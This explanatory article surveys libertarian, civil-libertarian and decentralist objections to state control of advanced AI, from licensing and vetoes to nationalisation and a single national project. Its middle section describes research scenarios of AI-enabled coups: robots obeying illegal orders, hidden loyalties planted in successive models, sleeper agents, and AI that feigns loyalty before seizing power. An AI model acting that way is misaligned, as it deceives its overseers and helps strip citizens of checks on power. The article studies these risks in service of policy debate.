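# Libertarian and anti-centralisation objections to state control of advanced AI

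## What state control of AI means and who objects to it

The dispute over state control of advanced AI is about whether the most capable systems should be controlled by the companies that build them, one government, several governments together, or nobody. State control means any arrangement that lets a government decide who may build, own or use such systems, from a licence requirement to outright ownership. Supporters think the technology is too dangerous, or too valuable, to leave to a handful of companies. Opponents include libertarians, free-speech advocates, software developers and researchers who study the risks of AI. They mainly argue that governments already command police and armies, and that giving them control of the most capable AI as well would remove the remaining checks on coercion.

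In December 2026, politicians in Washington are debating state control of AI. The heads of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that relies on the companies' own controls and auditors. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Democrats intend to write binding rules when they retake Congress next year, and some Republicans may help them. A September poll found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for a slower pace that month, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI had hacked another technology company. Trump dismissed talk of AI destroying the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He is more open to the government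 owning part of the industry, and answered "I might" when TIME raised the idea of government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### General law, licences and vetoes

Roughly in order of how much control they would give a government, from least to most, the proposals are general law, licensing, vetoes over release, government shareholdings, full ownership, a single national project, an international project and a worldwide ban. But a small shareholding without votes gives officials less power than a licence they can refuse to grant, and a worldwide ban gives no government the technology, though somebody has to enforce it everywhere.

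Strictly speaking, general law falls short of state control. It sets duties for everyone who makes or sells a product but does not restrict who may make one. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, for example, counts AI systems as products and subjects them to liability without proof of fault (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its main provisions would require developers of the largest models to disclose facts about them to the public, plan for severe risks, notify the government when something goes wrong and let outside organisations check their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill also goes beyond general law, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend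 a company's AI development when faced with an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN).

Under licensing, a developer needs permission first. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article of October 2026, argues for this from the limits of liability. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for a harm after it has happened. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that the AI companies themselves describe, so testing and permission have to come before deployment. (A bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies are promoting, would also create federal permits for advanced AI work, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.)

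A veto puts the burden on officials, who must act to stop a release, while developers may build without asking permission. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for such a power on 10 June 2026, writing that unsafe models should have their release "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's outline, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It also calls for safeguards against officials misusing the power, so some supporters of regulation also worry about overreach. In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own blocking power and a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI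 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Shares and outright ownership

Opponents of government ownership distinguish hard nationalisation, in which the state owns the developer, from soft nationalisation, in which the developer stays wholly or mostly private but the state gains influence through shares, contracts, vetoes or threats.

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has put forward the most ambitious share plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales, and a company that crossed it later would owe the tax too. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports the tax, describes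 it as an excise tax in newly issued shares. Under this description, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the public fund, halving each existing owner's percentage stake without taking any of their shares. The article cites a 1929 precedent in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would hold about $7 trillion in stock at current valuations. A yearly dividend of 5 percent would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions it thought harmful and push for policies it thought helpful. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders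 promises that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The fund would pay nothing for its shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose, but the dividend would shrink if the shares fell.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders gives two reasons for public ownership. The first is that the companies built their models out of books, songs, code and conversations from many generations, mostly without permission or payment, so everyone has a claim on the proceeds. He points to Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, and to Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil. His second reason is democratic control. He argues that a few billionaires should not decide the future of the technology on their own, so the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The oil funds are good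 precedents for the dividend but poor ones for government control, because Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies and does not run them.

Kalash would keep the state's financial claim on AI companies but drop its control over them. His version puts small stakes in a separate public fund, caps or suspends their voting rights, and gives the government no say over what models produce. He doubts that a government can credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at the same time. He also observes that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies, procurement and security vetoes rather than a seizure. This is why many objectors oppose these partial measures instead of waiting for full nationalisation.

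Socialist writers want full public ownership of AI companies. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* shares the premise that the public built AI and adds an argument from financial risk. Investors plan to put some $700 billion into the industry in a single year, and AI companies account for roughly a third of the stock market. The article argues that if the bubble bursts and taxpayers rescue the companies, the public should own them in return, which did not happen after 2008. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as an American model for such public enterprise. Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a federal dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and the Authority later extended public control over power in the region.

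The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, rejects bargains of any kind. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of men who have shown that nobody should trust them. He finds Anthropic's idea of a veto grotesque because the company's draft bill would have regulators block a model only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he adds that the owners should receive nothing and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. An objector would point out that Ackerman fears an industry that is embedding itself in the security state, yet his remedy relies on the president's security powers.

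### A single project, an alliance or a ban

A centralised AI project would put the training of the most capable models in one organisation. State ownership need not do this, since a government could own several AI companies and still let them compete. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a centralised project in *Situational Awareness*, a manuscript he released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. In his scenario, frightening demonstrations alarm Washington, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. This would not require formal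 nationalisation, and Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

He calls this a prediction, but he also defends it. He argues that a start-up cannot protect its models from the full force of Chinese espionage, and that rival companies cannot easily stop to fix a safety problem, whereas a single project with a lead could use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. He also thinks that the head of a company with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be able to overthrow the government. He admits that his case has a weak point, because he has no great confidence in the government's competence either. As of December 2026, Washington has not merged the laboratories, though the period he named has not ended. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building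 AGI were a government project", but called that unlikely on the current course.

The same chapter extends the project to allied democracies, modelled on the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, instead proposes that nobody build superintelligence. He argues that every government could in principle agree to a prohibition, because none gains from a technology that no one can control.

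### Why libertarians single out the state

The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state in a 1919 lecture as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows. A company that wants something from an unwilling person can offer money, withhold its product or dismiss them, and they can accept the loss and go to a rival. A government can order them to comply, fine them if they refuse, seize their property if they don't pay, and imprison them if they resist the seizure. They can escape its reach only by emigrating. If they sue the government, the case is heard by another branch of that government, whereas a company doesn't run the court in which it is sued.

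Libertarians conclude that state power differs in kind from market power, even that of a very rich company. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a millionaire, even one who is both neighbour and employer, has far less power over a person than the lowliest official with the coercive power of the state behind him. *No One Can Control the Future*, a reply to Sanders in the libertarian magazine Reason, applies this idea to AI and argues that a president has no right to people's production or profits just because they live where the state monopolises violence and infrastructure.

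Hayek himself acknowledged an exception to the distinction in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He wrote that a private owner could coerce people if he held the only spring in an oasis, since they would have to take his terms or go without water. A company whose AI everyone needed and nobody could replace would be in much the same position. So the libertarian argument depends on having several suppliers, and it weakens as their number falls.

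Advocates of a national project start from the same monopoly on force but draw the opposite conclusion. Aschenbrenner considers it a great achievement of civilisation that governments have the biggest guns, because people then settle their disputes in court. The American military could already seize power if it wanted to, he writes, but long-tested laws, courts and norms restrain it, as do generals who refuse illegal orders. He adds that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own arsenals. This argument is serious, but as the example of the generals shows, it relies heavily on people who can refuse orders. Objectors doubt that this restraint would survive once machines could do those people's work.

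### Who objects, and to what

Almost all the objectors reject a single national project, and most accept general law. They disagree about the space between, and for different reasons.

Free-market libertarians reject the most forms of state control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both hard and soft nationalisation, including profit-sharing "partnerships", and counts licensing among the burdens that would stifle new companies. It accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. For this group, even Kalash's passive shareholding goes too far. The objection does not follow party lines. The institute quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warning that nationalisation would speed up the fusion of companies and government, although the administration he served had taken stakes in a dozen companies within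 a year.

Civil libertarians care less about who profits from AI than about who can use it to silence or watch people. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, has warned in a passage the institute quotes against "a government monopoly on advanced AI", and equally against a few companies that owe their position to the government. The second warning is relevant to weaker forms of state control. A licensing scheme that left three approved developers, each anxious to keep its licence, could worry a civil libertarian nearly as much as public ownership, but a liability law that applied to everyone would not necessarily do so. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats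 socialists.

Decentralist technologists distrust any single holder of advanced AI, whether a government or a company. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, whose 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies first, which he calls d/acc. People in this camp tend to favour open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They therefore object to licences that would outlaw such models, and to centralised projects, whether run by one government or many. However, in a 2025 sequel Buterin supported liability rules and, if those proved too weak, an international mechanism for temporarily slowing the world's largest AI hardware.

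The last group consists of researchers who are not libertarians and who take catastrophic risk about as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. Many of them would welcome mandatory testing, and some would welcome a veto over dangerous releases. They fear power concentration, a shift of control towards fewer people, with fewer others able to refuse, expose or remove them. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, tentatively argued against the West having just one AGI project, largely for this reason. They would object just as much to a private company that was far ahead of all its rivals.

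## How a government with its own advanced AI could escape the checks on its power

Objectors doubt that Aschenbrenner's law-abiding generals could still restrain a government whose machines could replace them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers cannot coerce a population by themselves. They need soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers and taxpayers to pay for it.
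2. People whom a ruler needs can stop that ruler by refusing, resigning, leaking documents or going on strike.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems and robots could do most of these people's work.
4. Whoever commands the AI therefore needs fewer people's consent, and can carry out orders that too many people would once have refused.

### The people a ruler needs

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that rulers depend on cooperation, because a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and gets all the others from the people he oppresses. In August 1991 the hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union had tanks in Moscow and the head of the KGB on their side. But the KGB's commandos would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

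*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. It credits human control with helping to prevent a nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for the same kind of disobedience. It also makes the unusual suggestion that each country should insist on its adversaries keeping people in charge of their weapons, which would make both sides safer.

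A ruler with robots would not have this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots and uses them to suppress uprisings. Revenue from AI could also make a ruler less dependent on the public. Governments funded by oil or minerals are often less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect AI revenue to have a similar effect, because a government that could fund itself from a few AI projects would have less need for prosperous citizens. A public fund like the one Sanders proposes would lessen this effect by paying people a dividend, though they would then depend on the government for income.

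The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could loosen the checks on an American president, a claim he limited in an interview with Jack Goldsmith to the AI of the next three to five years, leaving AGI aside. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) starts from the premise that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). No president can read the work of some two million civil servants. AI could read it, check whether each agency was following the president's wishes, and insert those wishes into countless small decisions, according to a summary by the Law and Technology Workshop. Forethought points out that governments also have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce every minor rule against its opponents while overlooking its friends'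 violations.

Federal agencies had already reported 3,611 uses of AI by 13 April 2026, half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This count shows how quickly agencies are adopting AI, but not how often it replaces an official who might have refused to comply. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect that AI "will come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a later one.

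Some writers doubt that AI would make a ruler more secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that it would make authoritarian rulers less secure. Human officials obey partly because they fear punishment, but an AI system has no such fear, so a ruler would have little control over one that began to break the law or undermine the regime. Automation would also put many citizens out of work and give them a reason to revolt. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that whoever or whatever filters the reports and drafts the options makes the real decisions, while the ruler's role becomes ceremonial. It cites the Australian government's automated system for claiming debts from welfare recipients. The system's debt notices were presumed correct, and poor people found them almost impossible to challenge. Complaints that would have overwhelmed an ordinary office didn't reach the cabinet, and a royal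 commission eventually investigated.

Both objections give rulers a reason to be careful, but they should not reassure citizens much. The Australian ministers may have been trapped by their own system, but welfare recipients still got the bills. A robot army that disobeyed its commander would not necessarily obey the public. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that if AI systems only pretended to be loyal, a coup might succeed for a while before the systems took power from the people who had used them.

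### Three routes to a coup

Most of Forethought's report is about how such a loss of cooperation could end in a seizure of power. It deals with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. The report, published in April 2025, said such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes three ways AI could get round this.

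One way a government could escape these checks is to use AI that is openly loyal to its commander. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought the robots. A ruler would not have to automate the whole army either, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when they could stop the others from intervening.

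An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, passing every test and appearing to serve the army or the public while working for one person. This would be hard to arrange today, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But once AI systems do the research, the head of a project could order them to plant the loyalty in the next generation of models. Those models would plant it in their successors, until disloyal systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

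The paper considers the heads of AI projects, who could be public officials, the most likely culprits. In another scenario, set in 2030, the American government merges all frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them plant a secret loyalty in everything they build. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. The scenario is fictional, but it exposes a weakness in the case for state control. Supporters tend to assume that a public project would obey the elected government, but here the government's own appointee turns the project against the president.

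The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful AI, which could work even if the army had no robots. A government would have good reasons to keep the best hacking and weapons-design systems from the public, and a president could demand access to them on security grounds. In the report's slowest scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency and uses it to win landslide elections with perfectly judged messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people can object.

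The paper describes how a coup could happen but doesn't estimate how likely one is. It acknowledges uncertainty about how much better than people AI could become at political strategy. The conspirators would also need much better AI than everyone else. If opposition parties, courts and newspapers had equally good systems, their replies would be as well judged as the conspirators' messages.

### One Western project or several

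The size of that gap depends partly on how many organisations build the best AI. Hadshar and Davidson examined this earlier in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralising as merging the Western projects or closing all but the leader, so several companies that each needed official approval for a new model would still count as several projects.

They are fairly sure that a merger would concentrate power. A rival developer has the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it, but a merger would remove that rival and give its resources to the surviving project. Competition also pushes companies to sell good AI quickly and cheaply, which helps the rest of society keep up with the developers. A project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers. Finally, the president has limited time. Several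 developers would have to share the government's attention, but a single project would work so closely with the White House that the two would hardly be independent.

A merger's effect on safety is harder to predict. Rival companies may neglect safety to stay ahead, and a merger would reduce that pressure. But regulation could reduce it too, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to seem more responsible. Pooling American computing power might produce the lead over China that Aschenbrenner hopes to use to proceed more cautiously. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project, and politicians who had promoted it as a way to beat China would find it awkward to pause.

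Hadshar and Davidson are equally unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's own experts. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. They conclude that its models would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them. In answer to Aschenbrenner's worry about espionage, they see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

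Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure it would be good. A lot depends on their estimate, mentioned only briefly, that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is below 10 percent. They acknowledge that many others put it higher. Someone who put it at 50 percent could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce the risk of disaster even modestly.

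Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good central project and a bad one is larger than the difference between one project and several, so they would rather improve both arrangements than campaign for either. But they reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

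### An illustration with five bodies

A calculation with invented figures illustrates why the number of independent bodies matters. Suppose a president gives an unlawful order that needs five bodies to carry it out, for example the army, the police, the prosecutors, the tax authority and the agency that runs the government's computers. Each complies with probability 0.7, whatever the others do, so the chance that all five comply is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Now suppose one AI project can do the work of all five and also complies with probability 0.7. The chance that the order is carried out rises to 70 percent.

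The result depends heavily on the five bodies deciding independently. Suppose instead that, with probability *c*, some common influence makes them all decide alike, so that all five comply (with probability 0.7) or all five refuse. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. Each body on its own still complies 70 percent of the time, but the order now succeeds with probability

0.7 × *c* + 0.7⁵ × (1 − *c*).

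The order succeeds 27 percent of the time if *c* is 0.2 and 43 percent if *c* is 0.5. If *c* is 1, five bodies offer no more protection than one.

Formally separate agencies can come under the same influence simply because they share a boss. According to The UnPopulist, the Supreme Court's Slaughter decision largely ended the independence of federal agencies from the president, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Those agencies now have more reason to give the same answer. Shared software could have a similar effect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has already succeeded. Buying robots from several manufacturers would not help much if the manufacturers had all used the same project's AI to design the robots.

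The number of bodies also matters less if AI makes each of them more obedient. If the president replaced the staff of all five with AI systems that complied 95 percent of the time, the order would succeed 77 percent of the time. That is worse than relying on a single body of people. (The same figure shows what vetoes cost. If each of five bodies approved 95 percent of *lawful* orders, nearly a quarter of those orders would fail, which is one reason why supporters of a central project want fewer vetoes in an emergency.)

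An official's refusal achieves little if the ruler can ask somebody else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy refused too, and the third official in line carried out the order. If three officials each have an independent 70 percent chance of complying and the president needs only one, he gets his way 97 percent of the time. So extra people protect the public only when all of them must agree to carry out an order.

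### Checks inside a central project

If Washington created a single project, its designers could try to build in substitutes for the missing rivals. Forethought recommends a partnership with private companies rather than nationalisation, several organisations selling access to the project's models, and oversight by courts and legislators. No official should be able to take major decisions alone. One suggestion for the army is that junior officers each command a small group of robots, so that a general who wanted to use many robots would still have to persuade many people.

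Hadshar and Davidson doubted in 2024 that such arrangements would last. Companies in a competitive market share their AI because they would otherwise lose customers. In a single project, sharing would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and its leaders could reverse the policy. Hadshar and Davidson found no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

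The later coup report, which they wrote with Finnveden, gives a partial answer. Some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. A president cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and officials who lost access to information would have a reason to fight back. Many people who would seize power given the chance would not spend years removing obstacles first. This argument is persuasive when a government buys its AI from outside companies, but weaker when it owns the developer, because no outside supplier can then insist on the terms.

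*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out more detailed rules for a project under direct government control. Congress would set up a board of technical experts that could forbid the training or internal use of a new model. At each stage the engineers would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately if they suspected extreme danger. Staff could also challenge decisions anonymously through a representative, and a specialised inspector general would examine how the project managed its risks.

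These rules would make it harder to build a dangerous system by accident, but would do much less to stop a president from misusing a system that worked perfectly. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves the strategic use of AI to other officials. The report also excludes the concentration of power from its scope. A model could therefore pass every safety test and still help the government spy on the opposition. The Slaughter decision creates a further difficulty because one of the precedents for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a board of that kind would be a weaker check if the president could dismiss its members at will.

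O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch should need congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and they would decide before the AI had replaced anyone. But many members may share a loyalty to the president's party, and a Congress controlled by that party might approve almost anything.

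In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, a document it uses to train its general-access models. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If this training worked, a president who replaced civil servants with Claude would have a workforce that refused to help with an illegitimate power grab.

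However, every copy of a model has the same training. A government that owned the developer could change all the copies by retraining the model once, whereas an officer has to win over human soldiers one at a time. Specifying when a machine should refuse is also difficult. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires. Developers could train it to defer to a committee, but then the committee could stage the coup. Generals may not want weapons that can object to their orders anyway. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticises the document for concentrating on the dangers of centralisation while largely dismissing those of decentralisation and of states too weak to act.

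### Fragmented systems can escape oversight too

Systems already in use give mixed support to the argument's assumption that dividing control makes abuse harder. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems, four in democracies and two in autocracies. They followed each system from idea to current use, looking for features that expanded coercion or weakened accountability. They expected these features to depend strongly on the type of government, but found no clear pattern of that kind.

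| System | Where | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads vehicle licence plates | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identify suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for welfare fraud | City dismantled it |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends targets to the Israeli military | Reportedly no longer in use |
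| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines surveillance data for the police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by facial recognition | Expanding |

The two most centralised systems, in Xinjiang and Moscow, support the objectors' case. Few institutions could veto or restrain them. Moscow's authorities introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. They also arrested past protesters pre-emptively before major holidays. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not prevent this, because it exempts the security services and the police.

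The Israeli military's use of Lavender shows that the need for people's cooperation can stop being a check on power even when people still review each decision. The military stated that analysts checked each target against international law. But according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only whether it was a man, although the system made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. People with so little time and a quota to meet are unlikely to refuse to cooperate.

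Flock Safety is an awkward case for objectors to centralisation, because no central authority runs its camera network and, for that reason, nobody is clearly responsible for abuse. The private company has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data their cameras collect. Police officers must record why they search the data, but the reasons they give are often too vague to audit. Informal sharing also helps federal agencies get around state laws. Like Nixon searching for a willing official, an agency that needs data may need only one willing source. If five camera owners each independently had a 30 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one agreed.

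A libertarian could reply that the state is still the problem, because the cameras become coercive mainly when the police use them. That is largely true, but the police gained this power without owning the cameras or the company, and a campaign against nationalisation would not have stopped them. However, the study does not show that fragmented systems are as dangerous as centralised ones. It covers only six very different cases, relies on public information about secretive systems, and leaves the features that restrain abuse for later research. It also contains little directly about frontier AI, where the objectors' main concern is who trains the models.

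Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. The city's welfare department built it in-house, so private ownership played no part in stopping it. But the city worked with outside evaluators and disclosed its pilot results. Developers had found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners, and the evaluation showed that it performed worse than the process it was meant to replace. City officials cited those results when they shut it down.

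## Why objectors expect governments to run AI badly

Amsterdam's officials could see that SlimmeCheck was a poor system because they still had the old process to compare it with. A government that ran the country's only advanced AI project would have no such comparison. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) that Soviet planners likewise had no benchmarks to show which factories were performing badly. Objectors also think that officials would lack the knowledge to direct AI development well, and would often have reasons of their own to direct it badly.

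### What a planning board cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipping agent knows which steamers are leaving half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts soon go out of date, and they don't fit into statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality or location. A planning board that tried to collect them all would be working from old, simplified information, a difficulty economists call the knowledge problem.

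Prices offer a way around this problem. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without anyone ordering them to or telling them why.

This argument applies most strongly to the uses of AI. Suppose officials had to divide a national project's computing power between a hospital that wanted to read scans and a bank that wanted to catch fraud. If both had to pay, each would have a reason to work out what the computing power was worth to it. If the computing power were free, both would ask for as much as possible, and the officials would have to guess its value to each.

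Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies less clearly to research. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody would have to choose the experts. A government could assemble a panel that understood how today's models work. The panel might not pick the next successful method, but a start-up might not either, because nobody yet knows what that method will be. In research, the case for competition therefore depends more on the number of attempts than on who has the relevant knowledge.

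Safety methods draw on both central expertise and local knowledge. Experts in a central laboratory can test a model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but they are less likely to foresee a fault that a nurse in a particular clinic might notice on the first day. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay by an AI company, applies Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to a model's values as well, and concludes that users should be able to retrain models themselves. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nobody has hidden knowledge. The company builds customisable models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

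The knowledge problem also depends on the form of state control. A liability law requires officials to know very little in advance, while a licence requires them to judge a model before anyone has used it. Even a state-owned developer could use market prices if it bought its chips and sold its services in competition with others. The problem is worst for a single project that owns all the computing power for frontier AI, because it would have to decide nearly everything itself.

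### Five attempts or one

Having several projects choose independently raises the chance that at least one finds the right approach to a problem in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody knows the right approach and each project has a 20 percent chance of picking it. The chance that five such projects all miss is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 67 percent.

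A merged project would, however, have more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, merging five equal projects would put the new project roughly a year ahead of where each would have been. If every project makes a fresh choice each year with the same odds, one project needs five years on average to find the right approach, and the first of five independent projects succeeds in about a year and a half. Even with its one-year head start, the merged project would finish about two and a half years later than the first independent one.

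The head start becomes worth more than the extra attempts once each project has about an even chance of finding the right approach every year. The extra attempts also add less if the projects make similar choices. AI companies hire each other's staff and read the same papers, and if all five projects made the same choice nine times out of ten, merging them would lose almost nothing. Forethought mentions that a merged project could also keep competing teams, but the project's director could cancel four of them.

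*History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an opinion article in The Hill by a campaigner for lower taxes, cites the invention of the aeroplane as evidence that governments are bad at innovation. In 1903 the federal government was paying Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, to develop a flying machine. His machines crashed into the Potomac. Nine days after the last crash, the Wright brothers, who had spent about $2,000, flew at Kitty Hawk. One failed inventor cannot prove the general claim, but Langley's failure did little harm because the Wrights were free to make their own attempt, which shows why that freedom matters.

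### Officials with interests of their own

Even well-informed officials might choose badly. Public choice, a branch of economics, studies officials and voters as people with interests of their own, like buyers and sellers in a market. A main finding is that a small group with a lot to gain tends to beat a large group in which each person has little to lose. Suppose a licensing rule kept out new AI developers and cost each of 100 million users an extra $5 a year. The three licensed companies would share $500 million a year. Hardly any user would write to Congress over $5, but the companies could spend $50 million a year defending the rule and still gain $450 million.

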